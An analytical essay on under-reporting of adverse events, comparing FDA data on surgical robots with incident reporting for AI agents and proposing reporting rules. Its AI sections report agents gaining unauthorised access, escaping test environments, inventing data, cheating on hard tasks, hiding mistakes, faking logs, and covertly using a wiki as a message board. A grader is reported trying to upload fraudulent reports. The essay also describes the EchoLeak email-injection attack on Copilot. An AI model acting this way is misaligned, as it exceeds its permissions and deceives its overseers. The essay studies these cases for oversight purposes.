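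Clinicians who file for themselves do not necessarily write better reports. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* graded the 85 reports that the country's regulator received from health professionals in ten years on how fully the reporter had completed the form. It rated 52 "unqualified" and four excellent. No study seems to compare manufacturers' and surgeons' accounts of the same robotic operations, so it is hard to say how often the two would disagree.

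### Who gets the blame

Mishali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that hospitals and device companies tend to blame each other. A health ministry official said that the cases in which a company had admitted a product fault could be counted on two hands. The chief executive of a device company said that hospitals often avoid reporting events caused by their own mistakes. A deputy hospital director attributed about 80 percent of events to human error. That estimate may be the most credible because it went against the hospital's interest, though it was only one person's impression.

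Researchers who read MAUDE reports often find that operator error is the most common cause of accidents. *Prevalence and root causes of operating room fires in the United States* found this among the reports that gave a cause, and it cites reviews of electrosurgery and urology with comparable results. Users may cause most accidents, but one would also expect this result if manufacturers wrote most of the reports, and researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations by reviewing the same reports. Amoore (2014), in *A Structured Approach for Investigating the Causes of Medical Device Adverse Events*, objects to choosing between "device" and "operator", because these are often labels for a more complex failure that also involves the patient and the hospital's infrastructure.

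A company's reporting practices may affect whether an event is classified as a malfunction or an injury. *Food and Drug Administration Database Secondary Analysis* (Valdez-Sinon, Frost and colleagues, 2025) compared reports on TruClear and MyoSure, two similar tools for removing growths from the womb. Reporters classified 84 percent of the TruClear events as malfunctions and 68 percent of the MyoSure events as injuries. MyoSure may do more harm, but Valdez-Sinon and colleagues also suggest that the two companies may follow different reporting protocols.

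Makary compared the system to letting students grade their own exams, with a bonus for good marks and no checks. A manufacturer that attributes an injury to its own product risks lawsuits and lost sales, while one that blames the surgeon may only annoy a customer. There is little direct evidence that companies falsify reports, though. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR)* cites an analysis in which nearly a quarter of the device-related deaths in MAUDE were filed under other headings, such as injury or malfunction. Carelessness or uncertainty about the cause could also explain this.

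The manufacturer also makes a good main reporter because it can take the instrument apart, read the logs and compare the case with others. A hospital risk manager in Israel recalled a company replying that an event was the third in four months and already under global investigation, which no single hospital could have known. Some companies train their staff to recognise an adverse event in a customer's casual remark or odd question.

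The manufacturer still relies on hospitals to tell it about adverse events. When Makary's team criticised the reporting of da Vinci injuries in 2013, Intuitive replied that it could report events only after becoming aware of them, according to KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?*. The audits support this point. The manufacturer should probably investigate and file the report, but the regulator should also get an account in the hospital's own words. Under the present rules, the FDA gets that account directly only after a death.

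### Who knows what about an AI agent's failure

More parties are involved when an AI agent fails. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what developers, deployers and users would need to provide for an investigation. The first three rows of this table draw mainly on that paper, and the other two on the cases of 2026.

| Party | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
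|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and changed the model; any activity logs it has kept; similar failures at other customers | What the task was for and what damage followed |
| Deployer | The agent's purpose, its permissions, the damage to the business | What changed inside the model; whether others had the same problem |
| User | What they asked for, which accounts they connected, the settings on their own machine | What the agent did between the request and the result |
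| Injured third party | The damage and any traces on its own systems | Whose agent it was and what its task was |
| Outside researcher | Public traces; how the available models behave in tests | The private logs and, often, the model version involved |

A broken surgical instrument still exists after the operation, but an agent's failure may leave no evidence. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Such agreements protect confidential data, but they remove the main argument for making the developer the chief reporter, which is that it has the records.

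Suppose the wholesaler whose agent pays its suppliers has one of these agreements, because the invoices contain bank details. The agent sends a payment to the wrong account, and the supplier complains two months later. Even if everyone involved is honest, they may be unable to say what went wrong. The wholesaler can see the invoice and the payment, but its records name the product and not the model version that ran that day. The developer has since updated the model and knows what it changed, but has no record of what the agent read or why it chose that account. The supplier knows only that the money never arrived. A researcher could test the current version, but it may no longer make the mistake.

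The problem gets worse when an agent uses other companies' tools or passes work to other agents. Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected the views of 23 experts, warn that the people involved may give different accounts of what happened, with no single true version among them. They also point out that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up slowly.

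Outsiders sometimes find faults that the developer missed. Researchers at Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. But Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information why the agent had obeyed the email or whether the fix was adequate, because they would have needed Microsoft's logs and system documents.

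### What developers disclosed in 2026

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, including unauthorised access to outside systems, invented data and attempts to hide mistakes. Most of the cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to notice or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four cases it added that week were all from June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September.

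These delays occurred even though many of the cases came from OpenAI's own training and testing, where the company was developer, deployer and user at once. It did not have to wait for a customer to complain or ask anyone else for logs, but it still missed events that it later rated as critical. In one of those events, an automated grader (an AI model that marks other models' work) did not consistently flag the agent's conduct. The most recent case, from October 6, involved a grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports on its own findings. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, which may raise the number of cases it finds even if its agents behave better.

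OpenAI publishes these cases under a voluntary framework that it introduced in September, so it can still leave cases out. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI had admitted its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc".

OpenAI wrote the framework after outsiders exposed a case it had not disclosed. Its agents had been using a long-dormant German wiki for software developers as a message board. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported that, days later, researchers said they had traced the agents to at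 least 12 more websites.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that it had considered the wiki case similar to misbehaviour it had already described. The company made that decision itself, much as a device manufacturer decides that a malfunction is not reportable. OpenAI did report the case to the European Commission, which confirmed this but would not say when the report had arrived (Fortune, 2026). The public learned about the wiki from the researchers.

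Anthropic made a similar disclosure after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack in July. Its models had escaped their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies later published fuller accounts and admitted that the incidents had gone further than they first reported. They attributed the incidents mainly to small operational mistakes that gave the models internet access, and to tasks so difficult that the models resorted to cheating. First reports are often incomplete for innocent reasons, and the device rules allow for this by requiring supplementary reports. The AI companies had no such duty to the public, though journalists and outside investigators were pressing them for answers.

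Voluntary disclosure can also make the more open company look worse. The nonprofit METR searched public documents for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and found 24 incidents with enough detail to use. Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes with new models) supplied 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three. The difference mostly reflects how much each company had written about its failures at the time, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. Two further incidents came from companies that shared them only anonymously.

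### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor take most of their cases from news articles, so they do not depend on developers' willingness to report. They cover many companies and kinds of harm, and they can include events that a developer would rather not disclose. According to Ezell and colleagues, the databases' entries support broad classification, for example by sector or type of harm, but lack the activity logs, system details and tool information needed to establish a cause. Two crashes of the same self-driving car could be put in the same category even if one happened after another vehicle braked suddenly and the other after the car misread a stop sign.

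The OECD monitor's entries on the OpenAI incidents show how thin this information can be, and an investigator would have to go back to the original sources. An AI system writes the summaries, and the OECD states that they do not represent its official views. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) reports more than 18,000 messages, while SiliconANGLE reports about 17,000 posts. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) mentions breaches at other companies but adds that no agents left OpenAI's network, without reconciling the two statements.

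News coverage also favours dramatic events at famous companies. A wholesaler's misdirected payment would be unlikely to make the news, even if the same fault had affected hundreds of firms. Some of these smaller cases appear on social media. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts that users posted on X. But people post what strikes them as odd or funny, and they can only post what they have noticed.

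### Who should report on AI agents

Like device manufacturers, developers should be the main reporters, because only they can examine the model and compare cases across customers. But the evidence from 2026 suggests that others should report too, since developers and outsiders each had information the other lacked. Outsiders exposed the wiki case, while Services Australia seems to have learned of the Medicare portal breach only because OpenAI wrote to it.

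The US state laws require only developers to report. California also lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, but a wholesaler is unlikely to know whether its loss counts as one. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act is closer to the hospital rule. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell both the provider and the authorities about a serious incident, though it will not apply before December 2027.

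A workable rule for agents would require deployers to report serious failures to the developer and send the regulator a copy. The deployer would describe what happened and give the time and a session number, so that the developer could find the logs before deleting them, but should not have to diagnose the cause. Developers would have to show deployers which model version is running, and deployers with zero-retention agreements would have to keep their own logs. Researchers and injured third parties could send what they have to the same regulator, which could attach it to the developer's report.

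## How many events go unreported

Researchers can't count unreported events directly, so they estimate the number by comparing the regulator's files with other sources, such as court records, hospitals' own counts of failures or data from the machines. For surgical robots, these comparisons suggest that the FDA receives reports on between a sixth and a half of malfunctions, but even that range is uncertain.

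### Checking the files against press and court records

Cooper, Makary and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2013) compared FDA data on the da Vinci with court records and news reports to look for unreported events. The FDA data covered nearly 12 years and contained 245 events (71 deaths and 174 injuries). According to the trade news site MassDevice, eight cases had not been properly reported to the FDA. Five had no report at all, and two were reported only after the press had covered them. KFF Health News describes a patient who was injured and died in 2009. The FDA received a matching report in 2010, two weeks after The Wall Street Journal wrote about the case.

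The eight cases show that even serious harm can go unreported, but not how often it does. The five missing cases can't be added to the 245 to conclude that 2 percent were missing, because the team could find missing cases only among events that had attracted a lawyer or a journalist. Most injuries attract neither. Keenan and colleagues count just 61 US malpractice cases over robotic surgery between 2006 and 2021, and most alleged negligent surgery, which need not involve a fault in the robot.

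A case can also look missing from the database because researchers failed to find it. Published reports name neither patients nor hospitals, so researchers have to match cases by date, type of operation and outcome. Even simple counts of reports in the database differ. For 2012, the medical journal CMAJ gives 1,595 da Vinci reports, while *Safety Implications of Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2013) gives 1,043, probably because the two counts treated duplicates and dates differently.

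Researchers must also decide which events someone should have reported. MassDevice mentions a case where surgeons cut a patient's aorta by mistake because they could not feel how firm it was. This could count as a surgeon's error or as a flaw in the robot, which gives no sense of touch. The Johns Hopkins team wanted such errors to count as device-related because they are more common in robotic surgery than in conventional surgery.

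Intuitive asked the team to measure under-reporting in open and conventional keyhole surgery as well. The request was reasonable, because without such a study nobody can tell whether reporting is worse for robots than for other equipment.

### Estimating the total from two lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator holds 200 reports of robot injuries from one year. Court records describe 50 injuries, and 20 of those are also in the regulator's files. The regulator therefore has 40 percent of the court cases. If the court cases are a fair sample of all injuries, it also has 40 percent of the total, which must then be 500:

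200 × 50 / 20 = 500

The two lists together contain 230 different injuries (200 + 50 − 20), so 270 appear on neither.

The method comes largely from ecology, as Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) explain in *Recapture or Precapture?*. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later estimates the population from the share of a second catch that carries the mark. The estimate works only if being caught once does not change a fish's chance of being caught again.

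Publicity breaks this condition for injuries. Suppose that 10 of the 20 shared cases are in the regulator's files only because a newspaper covered the lawsuit and the manufacturer then filed a report. Without the coverage, the regulator would have had 190 reports, and the lists would have shared 10 cases:

190 × 50 / 10 = 950

The true total would be 950 injuries, and the regulator would have reports of only 21 percent of them. Jones and colleagues call cases "precaptured" when they reached one list through the other. The report that reached the FDA two weeks after the Wall Street Journal story may well be an example.

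Poor matching raises the estimate. If the researchers recognised only 15 of the 20 shared cases because the regulator had removed the names, they would estimate 667 injuries instead of 500.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Rolland, Garnier and colleagues, 2021) used the method at a French university hospital. Specialists reviewed the records of more than 3,600 hospital stays and found 460 in which a drug had damaged the patient's kidneys. French law obliges health professionals to report, and they had reported 67 cases to the national drug safety system. Of these, 59 were also among the 460 found by the specialists. With a small correction for sample size, this gave an estimated total of 521 cases, so the safety system had received 12.9 percent of them.

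The reported cases in France were more severe than the others, so not all cases were equally likely to be on the list. This probably had little effect on the estimate, because the review of hospital records had already found 88 percent of the estimated total, and only 53 cases were left to estimate with the formula.

The results are much less reliable when every list is incomplete. Jones and colleagues tried to estimate the number of problem drug users in England from records of treatment, arrests and probation, which together contained 192,551 people. They tested 11 statistical models with different assumptions about how the lists were related. Four models fitted the data perfectly, yet their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000 people. Choosing between them requires finding out how people get from one list to another.

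No study seems to have made such an estimate for surgical robots. Researchers have instead compared rates.

### Comparing reported rates with observed rates

In FDA data, Alemzadeh and colleagues found malfunction reports for 0.46 percent of robotic procedures. Studies by individual institutions found malfunctions in an average of 3 percent of procedures. If both figures measured the same thing, the FDA would have received a report on roughly one malfunction in six.

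The hospital figures and the FDA rate probably do not measure the same thing. A hospital that studies its own robots can count every fault the staff notice, including one that a restart fixes before the operation. The device rule does not cover every such fault, so part of the gap comes from events that nobody had to report. The hospital figures also ranged from 0.4 percent, slightly below the FDA rate, to 8.0 percent, 17 times the FDA rate.

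A newer average is much lower. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million procedures and found malfunctions in 1.0 percent of them, about twice the FDA rate. But the studies averaged more than 130,000 procedures each, far more than a single hospital could perform. Some must have used large databases, possibly including MAUDE, in which case comparing the two rates partly means comparing MAUDE with itself.

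Injuries are even harder to compare. Alemzadeh and colleagues found reports of injury or death for 0.08 percent of procedures, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2 percent. Many complications, such as infections, would have happened with any technique, so the gap is weak evidence that device reports are missing. The team assumed that few injuries and deaths went unreported, because the FDA requires manufacturers to report them. The five cases that Cooper and colleagues found in court and press records are a reason to doubt this.

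The share of missing reports is also unlikely to stay the same from year to year. In an appendix, Alemzadeh and colleagues point out that the standard corrections for under-reporting assume a constant share. That assumption is poor for a period when Intuitive changed how it reported cable breaks.

Data from the machines avoid some of these problems, because the robot records a fault whether or not anyone fills in a form. *AUA 2025*, a conference report (Pham, 2025), describes the surgeon Marco Paciotti's analysis of Intuitive's database. The analysis covered 1,835,192 operations worldwide in 2022 with two da Vinci models, the X and the Xi. The robot produced at least one troubleshooting alert in 2.45 percent of them. That is fairly close to the 3 percent in the older hospital studies, perhaps because hospitals counted the same minor faults.

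These data also include operations that surgeons abandoned or converted to another technique, which are harder to overlook than a brief alert. For comparison, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) reviews reports in the FDA's MAUDE database from January 2015 to June 2025.

| Per 100,000 procedures | Intuitive's database, 2022 | FDA reports, 2015 to mid-2025 | Ratio |
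|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 70 | 2.1 | 33 |
| Converted to another technique | 50 | 21.8 | 2.3 |
| Both together | 120 | 23.9 | 5 |

The combined figure is probably the most reliable, since analysts might disagree about whether an operation was abandoned or converted. It suggests that about one in five of these interruptions reaches the FDA. Some of the rest may not have been reportable, for example if the team noticed a fault and sent the patient home before making a cut. The FDA may also receive few reports from hospitals abroad, but both rates appear to use worldwide numbers of operations. One in five is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how well people report.

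### The number of operations

A poor denominator can make a reporting rate as misleading as missing reports can. Hsieh and Huang counted 66,651 reports over an estimated 15.9 million procedures, or 420 per 100,000. Alemzadeh and colleagues found a higher rate for 2000 to 2013, roughly 600 per 100,000, but they divided by operations in the United States. The 15.9 million procedures are probably worldwide, since Intuitive counts just over 20 million patients worldwide up to the end of 2025. If most reports come from American hospitals, the larger denominator alone could explain the lower rate.

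For many devices, nobody outside the company knows how many are in use. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* examined 1,016 reports on magnetic rods that straighten children's spines. The manufacturer did not provide the number of children with the implant, so the researchers took a published figure of 3,000 patients in 2019 and guessed that another 3,000 had received it since. From that total, they estimated one adverse event for every six children. Most children have two rods, so that is about one event for every 12 rods.

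Insurance claims miss many robotic procedures, so they are a poor independent check on a manufacturer's figures. *Claims-Based Studies Underestimate Adoption of Robotic Surgery* (DuCoin, 2026) summarises a study of almost 3 million procedures in which billing codes identified only 58 percent of the robotic ones. A researcher who used those codes to count procedures would overestimate the rate of adverse events by about 70 percent. Intuitive's own count of da Vinci procedures is probably still the best available.

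Comparisons between specialties also depend on whether events are counted per procedure or per hour. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 233 injuries, deaths and conversions per 100,000 procedures in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, 2.2 times the 106 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. If the first group of procedures takes four hours at the console and the second takes two and a half, as Keenan and colleagues assume for complex and routine procedures, the ratio per hour falls to about 1.4.

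### A robot with thirty times the injuries

Hsieh and Huang also compared da Vinci models. The SP, which works through a single cut, had a reported injury rate 29.9 times that of the X and Xi. Its reported rates were also higher for deaths (6.2 times), conversions (9.4 times) and abandoned procedures (16.1 times). The SP may be more dangerous, but several other things could also raise these ratios.

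Surgeons and manufacturers may report problems with a new machine that they would handle without a report on a familiar one. Something similar seems to have happened with a newer type of implanted defibrillator, which sits under the skin and has no wire in the heart. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* puts reports of unnecessary shocks at 3.5 percent of the newer devices distributed and 0.2 percent of the older type, although a trial and large registries had found similar rates of unnecessary shocks for the two.

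Surgeons may also use the SP for a different mix of operations. They use it to operate through the mouth, for example, and head and neck surgery has a poor record with any robot. For 2007 to 2013, before the SP came into use, Alemzadeh and colleagues found nine times as many reported deaths per procedure in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in the other specialties.

Another possible cause is an error in the denominator, the estimated number of operations. Surgeons have performed relatively few operations with a new model, so an error in estimating their number has a large effect on the ratio. If the true number of SP operations were twice the estimate, the injury ratio would fall from 30 to 15. The company may also have learned of more injuries because it followed patients closely after introducing the model. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices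 for treating irregular heartbeats, warns that time on the market, number of procedures and manufacturers' reporting practices all distort comparisons between models.

Clinical studies don't show a thirtyfold difference. *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of Clinical Outcomes*, by Patel, Yankovsky and Kreaden, combined 32 studies with 2,440 SP patients and 7,897 patients of the multi-arm models. The two groups had similar rates of complications, conversions to open surgery and deaths within 30 days. However, all three researchers work for Intuitive, almost all the studies were retrospective, and there were too few patients to rule out a difference in rare failures. If the X and Xi had about the average rate of reported injuries, 55 per 100,000, the SP's rate would be around 1.6 percent. An increase of that size could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary complications of cancer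 surgery.

The death ratio is probably the better guide, because people are less likely to leave out a death than a minor injury. It is only a fifth of the injury ratio, which suggests that reporting habits explain a good part of the thirtyfold difference in injuries. Even so, a sixfold difference in deaths would justify a closer look at the SP, starting with a comparison of the same operations on both types of robot.

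### Finding what AI developers leave out

News databases are the obvious source to match against developers' reports on AI agents. But the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are of little use for checking each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the two probably share many sources. A story that reaches one is likely to reach the other, so their overlap would be large and an estimate of total incidents based on it would be much too low.

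Publicity would also distort a comparison between either database and developers' reports, because developers are likely to report incidents that newspapers have already covered. The counts would be hard to compare too, because both databases sometimes combine related events. For example, an investigator would have to decide whether OpenAI's agents caused one incident or at least 13 when they used the German wiki and at least 12 other websites.

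Better sources would be records that people keep for their own reasons, such as insurance claims, bank files on disputed payments, and organisations' logs of break-ins to their systems. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* matched two injury registers, one with 70,063 injuries and the other with 44,075, to estimate how many injuries both had missed. It found 31,189 injuries on both registers and estimated that about 13,500 more were on neither. Under-reporting was 50 percent higher among workers in precarious jobs than among those in standard employment. With AI agents, the losses that go unrecorded may be those of small businesses without technical staff.

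An AI agent's activity log is the closest equivalent to the French hospital's records. A regulator could draw a random sample of the agent's runs, have reviewers look for reportable events, and check how many of these the developer had reported. If the reviewers found 40 events and the developer had reported 10, the reporting rate would be about 25 percent. This would be much more informative than searching the news, because it would include failures that nobody outside the developer had noticed.

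The sample would have to be large or well chosen. If reviewers find no incidents in 10,000 runs, they can conclude only that the rate is probably below three in 10,000. A developer with a billion runs could still have 300,000 incidents. Reviewers should sample more heavily from runs in which the agent acted on outside systems or set off an alert, and correct for this when they estimate the total.

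Agents can also fake their logs, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face hack. A reviewer who relies on the log may miss the same events as the developer's monitor, and their two lists would agree closely even though both were incomplete. Part of the check therefore has to use records that the agent cannot alter, such as the server logs of the systems it visited. If a zero-retention agreement applies, the regulator would have to ask the deployer for its logs.

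### What to divide AI incidents by

A count of incidents means little for a product whose use is growing quickly, so *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents. Dividing incidents by use does not correct two other problems that the paper warns about. Media-based counts can rise because the public is paying more attention, and company figures such as account bans depend on how much the company invests in detection.

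The unit can even reverse a comparison. In this invented example, one agent pays invoices and another does long research projects, and each has 10 incidents in a month:

| | Invoice agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent-hours | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Actions with outside effects | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 tasks | 0.1 | 10 |
| Incidents per 1,000 agent-hours | 2 | 1 |
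| Incidents per 1,000 outside actions | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The research agent looks 100 times as dangerous as the invoice agent per task, but half as dangerous per hour. Tasks are easy to count and resemble surgical procedures, but one task may take a minute and another a week. Rates per hour can also mislead, because faster chips that let an agent do the same work in half the time would double its incident rate without changing its behaviour.

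The best main denominator for harm to other people is probably the number of actions with outside effects, such as payments, messages, deletions and commands to someone else's server, because an agent can do damage through them. Requests to outside systems should also count, since the Medicare portal breach began with requests to a public website. But they should be counted separately from payments and deletions, or a developer could lower its rate by having agents load more web pages. The number of tasks would still be useful as a second figure, particularly for harm from bad advice to the user.

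Developers would have to publish most of these numbers, because only they can add up use across all their customers. Intuitive publishes procedure counts for the da Vinci, but many AI developers have published no equivalent. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' securities filings, had to leave out private companies, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Lawmakers would therefore have to require usage figures, for instance as a public annex to the quarterly summaries that large developers already send to California.

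The figures should be separate for each model version, and for internal runs and customer use. Dividing incidents from OpenAI's own training and testing by the number of customer tasks, for example, would make no sense. Large deployers would also have to contribute, because a developer may see that its agent sent a payment instruction without knowing whether it moved real money or went to a test account. For models that anyone can download and run, the developer cannot count use at all, so the deployers' figures would be the only ones.

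## What a report records and what it leaves out

A report can reach the FDA on time and still not explain what happened. Of the surgical robot reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, nearly half did not identify the type of surgery, and almost a third of the death reports they read gave no usable cause. Reports on AI agents could contain even less information, because the evidence is mostly digital and companies often delete it within weeks.

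### Missing fields and missing causes

The type of surgery was missing from 4,903 of the 10,624 reports, or 46.2 percent. Whether a reporter gave it depended heavily on the outcome:

| Type of report | Reports | Type of surgery missing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 144 | 7 | 5% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 109 | 8% |
| Malfunction | 8,061 | 4,476 | 56% |
| "Other" or no event type | 1,028 | 311 | 30% |

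Reporters usually named the operation if a patient was harmed, but often left it out otherwise. The omission is understandable, since a damaged cable looks much the same after any operation, but it makes the malfunction reports less useful, and those reports hold most of the information on how the robots failed. Alemzadeh and colleagues compared surgical specialties only by injuries, deaths, and operations that the team converted or rescheduled, so we can't tell from their comparison whether instruments broke more often in heart surgery than in gynaecology.

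The cause of an event is harder to recover from a report than the type of surgery. Among the reports filed up to 2012, 27 of the 86 on deaths (31.4 percent) and 77 of the 410 on injuries (18.8 percent) gave no usable cause.

The count of death reports that lacked a cause, 27 of 86, may be too low. In a 2015 preprint of the same study, Alemzadeh and colleagues attributed only 19 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and left 24 out of every category. The published table lists 43 deaths under inherent risks, exactly 24 more. The researchers may have reread those reports and had good reason for the change. But in both versions they write that most of the death reports contained little or no information, which would be odd if only 27 lacked a cause.

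Even a stated cause may not explain much. The team linked 254 of the 410 injuries to device malfunctions, but this only identifies the machine as the source of the problem. An engineer would also need to know which part failed, what condition it was in before the operation, and what the surgeon was doing with it when it failed.

Recent reports on other kinds of devices also contain poor information. Among the FDA's problem codes for all devices from late April to late August 2026, 17,981 entries read "Insufficient Device Problem Information". In another 15,295, the reporter chose the code for problems that no existing code describes. (These are counts of entries, and one report can have several codes.) The two codes call for different remedies, and a form that offered "unknown" for both would hide the difference. In the first case someone has to investigate further, while in the second the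 reporter may know exactly what happened and only lack a code for it.

### MAUDE report 2240665

The chest operation in which the surgeon had the camera worked by hand is number 2240665 in MAUDE. Alemzadeh and colleagues use it to show how several causes can combine to injure a patient. Any of them could have appeared in a report as the only one:

| What went wrong | What followed | Likely response if this were the only recorded cause |
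|---|---|---|
| An electronic component failed | The robot went into a non-recoverable error | Replace the part |
| Training and troubleshooting procedures were inadequate for such errors | The team lost time trying to clear the error | Train the staff |
| The surgeon carried on with the camera worked by hand | The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide escaped and the patient was injured | Blame the surgeon |

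Each response would be reasonable, but none would be enough. A new component would not help the next team that faces a different non-recoverable error, and better training would not stop the component from failing. If the report had allowed only one cause code, the reporter would probably have chosen the failed component. The decision to carry on by hand would not have appeared in the statistics, even though the patient might have gone home unharmed if the team had done a conventional operation instead.

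In their 2013 report, Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed the case with CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory), a method that treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst maps who gives commands to whom, from the manufacturer down to the robot's arms, and what information comes back. The team listed the case under the hazard of a prolonged operation. Its three examples of flawed control for that hazard were too little information on the surgeon's console, inadequate support from the company, and the surgeon's own decisions. This is more useful than the label "user error" because it directs attention to why carrying on may have seemed sensible. The researchers warn that outsiders working from a short narrative can't establish exactly what happened, only what an investigator should look into.

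The robot's error code would not have shown what happened either. Drugwatch's *da Vinci Robotic Surgery Complications* describes what is probably the same event, although it gives no report number. During an artery bypass in 2008, the robot displayed error 23. The staff restarted it, but the error came back. The surgeon then disabled the camera arm and tried to move the camera by hand for five or six hours.

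Error 23 means that two parts of the robot can no longer communicate reliably, according to the list of codes that Alemzadeh and colleagues extracted from the narratives. It appears in 28 reports. In one from 2012, the error occurred repeatedly about three and a half hours into an operation on the pancreas, the surgeon lost control of the robot's arms, and the team converted to open surgery. If Drugwatch's case is report 2240665, the two events share a code, but the surgical teams responded differently, and that difference is recorded only in the narratives.

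Some of the story remains unclear even with the narrative. According to the 2013 report, the surgeon decided to convert after half an hour of troubleshooting. In the published paper, the surgeon had the camera operated by hand "instead of converting". Both accounts could be true if the surgeon converted at the end, but a reader cannot be sure.

The date is also puzzling, because the 2013 report places the event in 2008, but its number falls between those of reports the researchers date to 2011 and 2012. If the FDA numbers reports roughly in order of arrival, this one arrived about three years after the operation, when staff would have had trouble remembering the details.

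Visible damage can mislead a reporter too. In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into the control software of the RAVEN II, an open-source research robot. When they sent the motors a constant, incorrect turning force, both arms jumped and their cables broke. Corrupted messages between the software and the motors had a similar effect. Someone who saw only the broken cables would probably have reported them as the cause, when they were the result of a software fault.

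The experiment used a RAVEN II rather than a da Vinci, so it shows only that such a mistake is possible. But MAUDE contains reports of arms that jumped. In one from 2012, an instrument cut an artery in the patient's chest and the team switched to open surgery. The preprint lists the type of surgery in that case as not available.

*Citizen Petition* (2026) asked the FDA in February to request a recall of all da Vinci 5 robots. It alleges that power failures during operations lead to long reboots, loss of the picture and of control, and possibly loss of the gas that keeps the working space open. If this is right, a report that recorded only "power failure" would leave out how long the team waited and what it did in the meantime.

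### Why the narratives stay vague

Often the hospital never returns the instrument, so the manufacturer cannot examine it. The manufacturer may then state why it did not examine the device, and a report can therefore meet every requirement without containing any findings.

Fear of liability probably also affects what reports say, because an injured patient's lawyer can read the narrative in MAUDE. A manufacturer has little reason to write that its component caused the injury if "may have contributed" is enough, and a surgeon has little reason to volunteer that switching to open surgery earlier would have been wiser. No study seems to have measured how much this affects the wording of robot reports, and a report may also be vague because nobody knows the cause.

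Many narratives also lack follow-up with the surgical team. At least 64 of the 86 deaths occurred after the operation, so a description of only what staff saw in the operating room would have missed those deaths. Alemzadeh and colleagues found one report labeled as an injury although the patient later died, and three labeled as injuries although, according to the text, nobody was hurt.

When the manufacturer asks for missing information, the person who answers may not have been present at the operation. The required fields also capture events better than decisions, since none of them is for recording why the surgeon chose one way of continuing over another. Somebody would have to call the surgeon and ask, preferably within days.

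### Three groups of causes in an agent incident

For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that expects several causes from the start. They adapted it from methods for studying human error, such as a classification used in aviation that traces an accident from the organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake. The examples in the last column of this table are invented and all end with the wholesaler's agent paying the wrong account:

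| Group | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) | The scaffolding cuts off long invoices, so the model never receives the page with the account number |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | The supplier database is offline, so the agent relies on an old email |
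| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The agent receives both the old and the new account number and chooses the old one |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean flaws that an observer can see in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. These errors are closest to the harm in the chain of causes, but they arise from the system and its context.

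They illustrate the four types of cognitive error with an agent that adds a payment service to a website. The agent might overlook a connection that already exists in the code (observation), or not realize that a subscription requires repeated billing (understanding). It might build its own form for card details even though a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles failed payments (action). A report that the agent "wrote faulty code" would cover all four, but a developer would need to know which one occurred to prevent it from happening again.

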